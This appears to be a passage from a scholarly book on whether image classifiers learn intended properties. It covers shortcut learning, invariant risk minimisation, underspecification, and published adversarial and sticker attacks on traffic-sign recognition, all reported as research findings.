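Two invented detectors show how much this can matter. One responds to red octagons and blinks at 93% of stop sign scenes and 3% of other scenes. The other responds to junctions, which it recognises perfectly. Where the builders took their photographs, 95% of stop sign scenes and 5% of other scenes are at junctions. The builders then move both detectors to a new town, where 60% of stop sign scenes and 50% of other scenes are at junctions. Half the test scenes in each place contain stop signs.

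| | Octagon detector | Junction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original place: blinks at stop sign scenes | 93% | 95% |
| Original place: dark at other scenes | 97% | 95% |
| Original place: accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| New town: blinks at stop sign scenes | 93% | 60% |
| New town: dark at other scenes | 97% | 50% |
| New town: accuracy | 95% | 55% |

Octagons look the same in both places, so the first detector keeps its accuracy. The second detector still recognises junctions as well as it did before, but its accuracy is now little better than chance because the town is different. The builders could not have predicted this drop from the detector's overall score.

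The original photographs could have distinguished a junction detector from an octagon detector, without any new ones being taken. Suppose the builders held out 3,000 of them, half with stop signs, and 75 of the 1,500 stop sign scenes were away from junctions. The junction detector would miss all 75, whereas the octagon detector, if it works equally well everywhere, would find about 70. But somebody has to think of sorting the results by junction, and the photographs have to include exceptions. If every stop sign in the collection stood at a junction and no other photograph showed one, this test would be impossible.

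### Learning from several environments

Builders could train a detector on photographs from several towns and look for features that work the same way in all of them, rather than wait for it to fail in a new town. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a statistical method based on this idea. The way a target depends on its full set of direct causes should stay the same when other things change, provided nobody interferes with the target itself.

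Peters and colleagues collect data in several settings, called environments. For each possible set of features, they test whether its relation to the target could be the same in every environment. They keep only the features that belong to every set that passes. If their assumptions hold, then with high probability all the features they keep are causes of the target. If the environments are identical, many different sets pass, sometimes all of them. The sets then have no feature in common, so the method sensibly returns no causes.

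The two places in the table can serve as environments. When the octagon detector blinks, the chance that there is a stop sign is 93/(93 + 3), or about 97%, in both. When the junction detector blinks, the chance is 95% in the original place and 60/(60 + 50), or about 55%, in the new town. Only the relation between octagons and stop signs is stable across the two places, so a builder has a reason to prefer octagons.

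But the share of correct blinks also depends on how common stop signs are, as it did on the driver's two routes. If only 2% of scenes in the new town contain stop signs, only 39% of the octagon detector's blinks are correct, and octagons no longer look stable either. Changing how common stop signs are amounts to interfering with the target, which is not allowed under the method. Builders can correct for this by giving stop sign scenes half the total weight in each environment.

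Peters and colleagues look for causes of the target, but an octagonal outline in a photograph is an effect of the stop sign. A stable effect is what we want a detector to use. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious" for a related reason. Some researchers apply it to any feature that correlates with a label without causing it, but if the label causes the feature, the correlation is genuine. For photographs, it is better to treat stability across environments as evidence that a feature will keep working than as proof that it causes the label.

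Testing every set of features is practical for a short list of named variables but infeasible for pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore adapted the idea to neural networks, under the name invariant risk minimisation. In their example, a network trained to tell cows from camels learns to label green landscapes as cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

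Engineers usually discard this clue by shuffling all the photographs together before dividing them into training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Shuffling makes the training and test photographs come from the same source, as the held-out test's mathematical guarantee requires, but it also hides which properties vary from place to place.

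Their method keeps the environments separate. It treats the network as two parts, one that turns a photograph into features and one that turns the features into an answer, and looks for features for which the same second part is the best one in every environment. In practice, training minimises this sum over the environments:

total = sum of [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope is the rate at which the error in that environment changes as we strengthen the network's final output, and λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. In the original place, junctions are strong evidence of a stop sign, so a network that gives them only moderate weight could reduce its error there with a stronger output. In the new town, the same network would do better with a weaker output. The two slopes can't both be zero unless the network stops using junctions. A network that uses octagons instead can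 make both slopes zero, because the same weight on octagons suits both places.

On artificial data from three environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that the method estimated the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training in every variation they tried, usually by orders of magnitude. But the choice of environments is crucial. They point out that two random halves of one collection don't count as different environments, because both have the same mixture of scenes. Splitting a collection by an arbitrary property produces differences, but can also create new false correlations and destroy the stable relation the builders were looking for.

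### Where the method fails

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed the method in a mathematical model where some features keep a fixed relation to the label and others vary between environments. In the simplest (linear) version, the method finds the features with a fixed relation if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, it relies partly on the varying ones. If 50 incidental features of street scenes vary from town to town, the method would need photographs from at least 51 towns, and real scenes surely vary in far more than 50 ways.

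Their result for more complicated networks looks worse. They prove that some network scores close to the best possible by the method's own measure and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments, but behaves like an ordinarily trained network in a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is almost zero. A good score by the method's measure therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will work in new environments. But the proof has the same limitation as Cappelen and Dever's appeal to the many properties that separate the piles, because it establishes that a bad solution exists without showing that training is likely to find it.

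More environments help only if the spurious features vary across them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can otherwise look invariant too. For example, if all the towns in the training data mount their stop signs on the same grey metal poles, and use those poles for nothing else, the pole will be as stable a predictor as the octagon. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proves that the method recovers the causal features, but the proof assumes that the environments are diverse enough, which is most of what we wanted to know about the stop sign detector.

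Some recent researchers build the environments themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests invariant risk minimisation on text classifiers, using training sets built so that the shortcuts vary in strength. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) construct groups of reasoning problems that share the same logic, because ordinary collections aren't divided this way. Such designs can work well against known shortcuts but offer much less protection against ones that nobody suspects.

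David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for its superiority over ordinary training "was limited". He blames this partly on the difficulty of the optimisation and partly on the labels, since "stop sign" or "no stop sign" conveys very little about *why* an answer is right. He now hopes to apply the idea to language models, by asking the same question in several contexts and keeping what the answers have in common. Unlike a classifier that only blinks a light, a language model may write out its reasoning and reveal that it called a bird a waterbird only because there was water behind it.

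Lopez-Paz also accepts that no general recipe exists for choosing environments, and notes that people mostly choose them when they select and alter training data. Grote and colleagues are similarly cautious about causal methods for coping with distribution shifts, which researchers have proved to work only under stylised conditions. They add that it can be hard to tell a spurious relation from a meaningful one when our causal knowledge of a subject is incomplete.

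We understand the causes fairly well for stop signs, at least. We know who puts the signs up, why they go where they do, and what they look like in the rain. A builder who suspects that the light responds to junctions rather than signs can test this by photographing a few hundred junctions shortly before and after the council installs signs there. If the light stays dark for the first set of photos and blinks for the second, and little else has changed, then the signs are causing it to blink, at least at junctions like those.

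## Experiments with new photographs and retrained networks

Photographing the same junctions before and after the council installs stop signs would separate the signs from one of the things that usually appear with them. Researchers have run similar tests on real classifiers, using pictures that show the target category without the things that accompanied it in training. They have also collected new test photographs by following the original procedure, and trained the same network many times to see whether the copies agree.

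### The tank detector that probably never existed

The best-known experiment of this kind probably never happened. In a common version of the story, researchers for the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. It classified every held-out photograph correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

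*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, traces the story back to 1992. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and what distinguished the tank pictures (clouds, shadows, trees or the way the film was developed), and none can be traced to a report of the experiment. The story most likely began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. No one seems to have confirmed his suggestion.

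The essay argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because engineers routinely brighten, darken and crop their training pictures at random and often start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. It acknowledges that badly chosen training data cause real failures, but argues that the story exaggerates them. It cites a 2011 comparison in which a car classifier scored 57% on photographs from the collection it was trained on and 36% on those from another, a large drop but far from total failure.

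### Coyotes in front of a new camera

The often-cited example of the cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). *Recognition in Terra Incognita* reports how a commercial image recogniser labelled three photographs of cows. Its top label for the cow in an Alpine pasture was "cow", with 99% confidence. Of the two cows on the beach, it missed one and gave nothing more specific than "mammal" for the other.

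Three photographs only illustrate the problem. Beery and colleagues tested for it with 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. Biologists fix these cameras in one spot in the wild, and heat or movement triggers them, so the background barely changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras had taken on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras. With empty frames left out, the network was wrong about 19% of the pictures from the familiar cameras and 41% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

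Backgrounds may explain only part of the rise in errors at new cameras. Beery and colleagues also trained a network on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. The error rates fell to 8% at familiar cameras and 20% at new ones, so errors still more than doubled. The places also differed in lighting and type of camera (some used infrared and some a white flash), and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The network trained on uncropped pictures also classified 59% of those from new cameras correctly, so it had learned something about animals that carried over.

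A network may rely on the background even when the animal alone would be enough to classify the picture. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two reasons for this by analysing simple linear classifiers. A classifier can sometimes fit the training pictures with smaller weights if it uses the background for most of them and memorises the few exceptions. A classifier trained in small steps also learns to use the background early, then takes a very long time to stop using it.

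Researchers still use Beery's photographs as a test. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the African savanna to study recognition across continents, which is harder than recognition with a new camera in the same region.

### A source tag on horse pictures

A horse called Hans became famous for appearing to understand human language, but investigators found that it was relying on the faces of its questioners. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that researchers now call a classifier that relies on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans".

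The best-known case in image recognition comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of classifier and a deep neural network, both trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the usual test. The team computed which parts of each picture contributed most to the answer. For some horse pictures, the older classifier relied mainly on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

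The team tested this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The neural network's response to the horse pictures hardly changed when the tag was gone. The tag is a real-world counterpart to the archive clerk's white dots, and a held-out test could not reveal the older classifier's reliance on it either.

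The older classifier also responded to a horse with a rider, and to wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. Its property S was therefore a mixture of horse parts and other features. The neural network also had a shortcut, for aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so engineers pad the edges of oblong ones, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes. The team missed this when they inspected individual pictures by hand, and found it only with a program that grouped thousands of results.

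So the two classifiers learned different properties from the same photographs, although the network had an advantage because it had already trained on other pictures. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a way to predict such differences. It assigns each feature a strength and finds that when two features occur together in training, a classifier usually relies on the stronger one. Strengths depend on the classification method, so a tag could easily be strong for one method and weak for another.

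### Chest X-rays from separate collections

The Covid detector that Vandenburgh discusses comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected Covid in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the collections separated the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

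DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays, mostly figures from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. To check whether this was because the scientific papers showed more obvious cases, the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in it. The loss remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

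The team then swapped the side markers in one pair of X-rays. These markers are small letters that usually appear on X-rays to show which side of the patient is which, and their style differed between the collections. After the swap, the network's log odds of Covid for the negative picture rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four of those raised the odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds, by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual pictures, so they show that the network used the markers and shoulders, but not how much of its overall accuracy depended on them.

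DeGrave and colleagues also found some evidence of genuine detection. They trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives. It altered the markers and the edges of the picture, but it also clouded the lungs, as Covid does. They conclude that a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at a new hospital. If men made up more of the Covid patients at both hospitals, a detector could pass the new test partly by recognising men. Machine-learning researchers often call a correlation "spurious" only if it fails on new data, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), and by that usage the detector's reliance on sex would not be a fault. Alfred might agree, but a doctor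 who has already taken the patient's sex into account would count the same evidence twice by relying on the detector.

The positive and negative X-rays from Valencia came from the same region, which should have made shortcuts rarer, but networks trained on them also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. Later work suggests that careful collection helps with particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to check whether sharpness or contrast alone separates the two classes. These features did so in COVIDx, a collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Passing these checks does not rule out other shortcuts.

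### Buses upside down

Pictures of everyday objects also tend to show them from familiar angles. *Strike (with) a Pose*, by Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), reports the test of vehicle poses that Buijsman cites. The researchers bought detailed computer models of 20 vehicles and ten things found in streets, and generated pictures of them on a plain grey background. Their main classifier was Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. It named 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects appeared in ordinary poses, compared with 77% for real ImageNet photographs. So neither the artificial pictures nor the missing background explains the later results.

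The team then placed each object at random distances and in random orientations. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly. In some cases, rotating an object by about ten degrees changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

The 97% error rate counts an upside-down bus as much as an upright one. Many of the random poses also put the object far from the camera, and a person would probably misidentify some of those pictures too. The network was generally less confident when it was wrong, so a cautious user could have filtered out many of the mistakes. The 83% and 3% figures are both correct for this network because they were measured on different lists of cases, as with lists A and B for the stop sign detector. Cars will regularly encounter signs on leaning poles, though rarely an overturned bus.

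A human driver who knows what a bus looks like can usually recognise one on its side. To see whether the network could learn to do this, Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of the 30 objects in difficult poses to its training. This didn't help it recognise *other* objects of the same kinds in such poses. Tsotsos and Luo similarly conclude, from a thought experiment, that a network may not be able to recover a feature such as an object's orientation in depth if the training pictures don't adequately represent it. They suspect that much of current networks' success on new pictures reflects "coincidental alignments", a phrase very close to Cappelen and Dever's.

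### Fresh photographs by the original recipe

The experiments above all change the pictures on purpose, but Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to change nothing when they built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They repeated the steps that had produced the old test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave paid workers the same type of labelling task as before. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students did the work of the original student labellers.

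Every classifier tested was less accurate on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Chance can't explain losses of this size, because the margin of error for 10,000 new ImageNet photographs is about one point. Another suspect was the repeated use of the old test sets. Researchers had been comparing their networks on the same photographs for almost a decade, so the scores might have become too flattering. In that case, the newest networks should have lost the most. On ImageNet, however, the results fell close to a straight line:

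new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A classifier that scores 70% on the old test scores 57.5% on the new one, and a classifier that scores 80% on the old test scores 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. The lead grew more on CIFAR-10, where each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new one. In both cases, the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new tests.

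Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. The held-out guarantee assumes that new photographs come from the same source as the test photographs, and this careful team tried to meet that assumption and failed. A builder whose detector passes a held-out test should therefore expect some loss of accuracy even on photographs that seem to come from the same source.

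The straight line is more encouraging. If classifiers got their high scores from peculiarities of the old photographs, a better old score would not so regularly mean a better new one. *Accuracy on the Line* reports the same strong relation for satellite images, wildlife cameras and a task of estimating the orientation of objects. Many researchers concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, but the line compares classifiers with one another, so it could not reveal a shortcut that they all share. If they all relied on junctions to the same extent, they would all lose accuracy in a town with different junctions, and their ranking would stay the same.

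### Where the straight line misleads

An average over many new photographs can also hide a group in which the relation is reversed. Suppose one stop sign detector relies heavily on junctions and scores 95% on the old test, while another relies on them less and scores 90%. We test both on 1,000 new photographs, of which 900 resemble the old ones and 100 show signs away from junctions or junctions without signs.

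| | Detector that relies on junctions | Detector that relies on them less |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 95% | 90% |
| 900 similar photographs: correct | 810 | 765 |
| 100 photographs with the pattern broken: correct | 20 | 50 |
| All 1,000 new photographs | 83% | 81.5% |

The detector with the better old score also has the better new score, yet it does much worse on the hundred photographs that expose its shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that real test collections can have this problem. They developed a method for searching the new pictures for coherent groups in which the usual relation between old and new scores fails, and found such groups in collections where the overall relation was strongly positive. Because the method searches specifically for failures, it shows that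 these groups exist but not that a user will often encounter them.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many popular collections meant to test for shortcuts don't include the kind of change that would make a shortcut harmful. A classifier can therefore do well on them while relying on a shortcut. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, two of the researchers give the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It would then miss patients who have not been treated yet, and who need the diagnosis most.

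The training data can also make the relation between old and new scores negative, so that classifiers that do better on the old test tend to do worse on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Teney, Lin and colleagues had already reported such reversals on real-world datasets in 2023, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

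A builder choosing between two detectors can still sensibly start with the one that scores better on the old test, but has to sort the results by junction to find out whether that detector relies on junctions.

### The same training with different random starts

The toy networks that began with different weights classified red lorries differently, even though they had trained on the same photographs. Cappelen and Dever's footnote suggests that two such networks must be detecting different properties. Researchers can test this by retraining a real network and changing only the random numbers.

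McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The team then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although the second doesn't follow from the first. The copies scored between 0% and 66% on these pairs. A network that relies on shared words gets every such pair wrong, and no one could tell from the ordinary test which copies did so.

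In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found a milder version of this with photographs. They trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet. The copies had almost identical scores on the ordinary test but differed more when the photographs were blocky or had unusual contrast. In a medical task, the copies also differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate networks will result.

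How far this supports the footnote depends on what counts as a property. If S is whatever makes a particular network respond, two networks have different properties if they classify even one picture differently, as almost any two will. If S has to be a feature that explains the response, networks that classify some pictures differently may still have the same property. Two thermometers with different amounts of mercury may give slightly different readings, but both respond to temperature. The BERT copies that scored 0% and 66% probably respond to different features, or at least rely on shared words to different degrees. Most of the ImageNet copies may differ only in how well they classify poor-quality pictures.

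Retrained networks can also learn the same wrong feature. DeGrave told Physics World that one set of published instructions can produce "a whole range of models" because training involves randomness, so the team trained and examined hundreds of Covid detectors. Changing the networks' design had little effect on their performance, while changing the data had a large effect. This fits the idea that a network will learn a strong enough shortcut from almost any starting point.

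Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. Suppose two copies of the stop sign detector give different answers for 10% of the photographs from a new town. One of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%, and at least one copy has an error rate of 5% or more. The builders can work this out without labelling any of the photographs. If the copies always agree, the builders can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong on a given photograph.

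### Networks that resemble each other inside

Another line of research seems to contradict the footnote. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A network turns each picture into lists of numbers on the way to its answer, and researchers call these lists its representation of the picture. Huh and colleagues compared the representations of many models and found that larger and more capable models had more similar representations. This was true even between models with different designs, and between image models and language models. They suggest that the models are all approximating the same underlying reality. If so, two large networks trained on stop signs might well end up with the same property, which might be the one the builders wanted.

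The comparison tests whether the same pairs of pictures are similar in both models. The toy networks show how this can mislead. Suppose a network represents a picture as its two inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Every stop sign in the piles is then (5, 1) in one network and (1, 5) in the other, and every negative photograph is (0, 0) in both. We measure the similarity of two pictures by adding the product of their first numbers to the product of their second numbers. For two stop signs, this gives 25 + 1 = 26 in one network and 1 + 25 = 26 in the other. For any pair that includes a negative photograph, it gives 0 in both. Every pair of pictures in the piles therefore has the same similarity in both networks.

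A red lorry, however, is (5, 0) in one network and (1, 0) in the other, so its similarity to a stop sign is 25 in the first and 1 in the second. We therefore can't tell from agreement between representations which of two features the networks rely on, unless the comparison includes pictures that have one feature without the other. A held-out test has the same limitation.

The evidence for convergence has also weakened. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, and those that remained were mainly on a local scale. Landau and Keren also object on philosophical grounds that a similar pattern of responses in two models doesn't establish what the responses are about. Real convergence would still matter to a builder,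 because it would make the outcome of training less dependent on luck. But convergence on the archive clerk's white dots would not make the networks any more useful on the road.

### Models trained on captioned pictures from the web

Many image models now learn without separate piles of positive and negative examples. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match hundreds of millions of pictures from the web with their captions. To use it as a stop sign detector, we can compare a photograph with the phrases "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a street" and see which matches better. Nobody has to collect a pile of stop sign photographs, so no clerk marks them all with a dot, and the signs don't all stand on the same street.

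Such variety should remove many shortcuts. According to the essay on the tank legend, large collections generally contain pictures from many people, places and cameras, and it is hard to find a simple trick that works for thousands of categories at once. But a shortcut can survive if it is common to the whole web. Beery and colleagues point out that people prefer to take well-lit, sharp pictures with the subject in the middle. A camera on a car may record a sign at the edge of a dark, blurred frame, and such pictures may be rare even among hundreds of millions from the web.

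CLIP scores highly on the standard tests of recognition in new settings, but *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that these tests are too easy for it. The settings within each test are not well separated, and CLIP's training data may have included similar or identical pictures. A photograph of a cow on a beach doesn't test recognition against an unfamiliar background if the training data contain many such photographs. As a harder test, the paper proposes training CLIP further on ImageNet and then testing it on a much broader range of pictures, including some with new categories.

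According to an overview in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), large gaps in accuracy persist when pictures come from naturally different settings, even for methods that do very well on artificial tests. The overview also cites an earlier comparison of 14 methods for coping with new settings, which traced most of their reported gains to inconsistent testing. In medicine, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. None of this shows that a model like CLIP relies on junctions to find stop signs, but a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that it doesn't, since those tests may contain neither unfamiliar pictures nor the changes that would expose a shortcut.

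For these models, a convincing test needs photographs that show signs without the things that usually appear with them, and that were not on the web when the company collected its training data. A builder can take such photographs by carrying a stop sign into a kitchen or onto a beach, for instance. But once the photographs are published, the next model may train on them, and the builder will then have to take new ones.

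## Experiments with deliberately misleading changes

Adversarial examples are chosen because the network fails on them, unlike a photograph of a stop sign in a kitchen, which is just an unusual picture. Researchers search for a change that alters a particular classifier's answer. In a famous case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people can see no difference. Cappelen and Dever use such cases as evidence for their argument. They doubt that the detector is really disposed to blink at stop signs if changes that nobody would notice can turn its light on or off.

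### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the toy networks with two inputs did. Suppose one takes in a photograph of 120,000 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Now change every number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If all the changes push the result in the same direction, it moves by

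120,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 4.7

A stop sign scored 3.4 in both toy networks, so a shift of 4.7 would be more than enough to turn the light off. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the result by only 0.014 if the weights are all about equally large.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was also the main reason deep networks are vulnerable, because engineers design them to behave almost linearly. That part of the explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes between a photograph and its altered version, and found it less linear in that direction than in a random one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say there is still no widely accepted explanation. The sum does at least show that a very simple classifier can have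 the problem if it has enough inputs.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A camera on a moving car would not pick up changes as faint as these on a real sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore used changes that people can see but would probably take for graffiti. They tested them on two small research classifiers that they had built and could inspect fully. One chose between 17 common American signs and correctly classified 91% of its test pictures. The other used a German collection, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and correctly classified 95.7%.

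In the lab, the team photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away. On the road, they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour with a phone camera on the car, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted a success only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the specific speed limit they intended and labelled a clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

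| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Lab photographs | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Printed poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers in the form of graffiti words | 67% | – |
| American signs | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The team cropped every picture by hand so that the sign was neatly framed. With rougher cropping, the black and white stickers produced the intended speed limit in about 70% of pictures for the first classifier and 60% for the second. In total, the first classifier got 90% of the pictures wrong and the second got 100% wrong. Both classifiers also had an easier task than a car's system, which has to find the sign before classifying it.

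### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial car's sign recognition. The largest comparison since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), had less alarming results. The team tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the team tried two versions of each of three published methods for hiding a sign from a classifier, 30 combinations in all, and drove past each altered sign three times.

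In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, the change worked in all three runs. Both targeted the stop sign function of the same car, and one used Eykholt's method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for changes tested on classifiers they were not designed for. With only three runs per combination, a change that works 60% of the time would still fail in all three about 6% of the time. But with no successes in 84 runs, it is very unlikely that most of the 28 work often.

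Wang and colleagues think memory may be one reason. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the team had hidden it, and cleared it only once the car had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, a change has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments, independent of each other, and the change works 90% of the time. It then hides the sign in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. Making the car display a false sign is much easier, because one success is enough. Even a change that works 10% of the time would succeed in 65% of approaches.

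A newer test, reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), fits this analysis. Altered signs made production cars display a false 5 km/h limit or a false warning about children crossing, with a 97% success rate over ten runs of each scenario. The test did not cover stop signs.

A car that stores its network's detections can therefore miss fewer stop signs than the network does. It can also respond to false signs more often, because it stores the network's false alarms too.

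### Do the changes reveal what the network was tracking?

Cappelen and Dever object to the word "misclassification" for these results. A light that stays dark in front of an altered stop sign is a mistake only if the network was a stop sign detector in the first place, which is the point in dispute. They prefer to say that the change reveals the property S the network was tracking all along. Whether the network's training history could settle what counts as a mistake is a separate question. Goodfellow and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion, comparing classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoints.

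Thesing and colleagues also take such cases as evidence that networks learn something other than the intended category. In some of the experiments they cite, changing one pixel changed the label, though it clearly wouldn't stop a person from recognising a cat. In others, adding a single faint pattern to every picture in a test set changed more than 90% of the labels.

The point about the word is fair, but we can describe the results without it. The sign is still there and people still see it, but the light has gone out. This shows that S and stop signs do not always coincide, which is not surprising by itself. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a small change can move a picture across a linear classifier's boundary without moving it across the correct one. These conditions are easy to meet if the classifier and the correct rule weight the pixels differently.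 A classifier could have this weakness even if it were right about nearly every photograph anyone will ever take.

We would need more evidence to conclude that the network was *never* responding to stop signs. On the proportion account, a few very specific failures don't remove a disposition, just as one weak corner doesn't make the concrete block fragile. There is also some evidence that a sign's appearance affects how these networks classify it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tried to make research classifiers mistake various traffic signs for others. The hardest change was from a stop sign to a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different. If S had nothing to do with how stop signs look to us, it would be odd for that difference to matter.

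### Do they mask a disposition that is still there?

The stickers could instead be a mask that only blocks the response, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. They don't alter the network's weights, and the network reads a clean sign correctly from the same position. The sticker study's detailed results also give this reading some support. When the black and white stickers made the first classifier answer "speed limit 45" in the lab, its second choice was "stop" in 13 of the 15 positions. There were 16 possible second choices, so the classifier was probably still responding to something about the stop sign.

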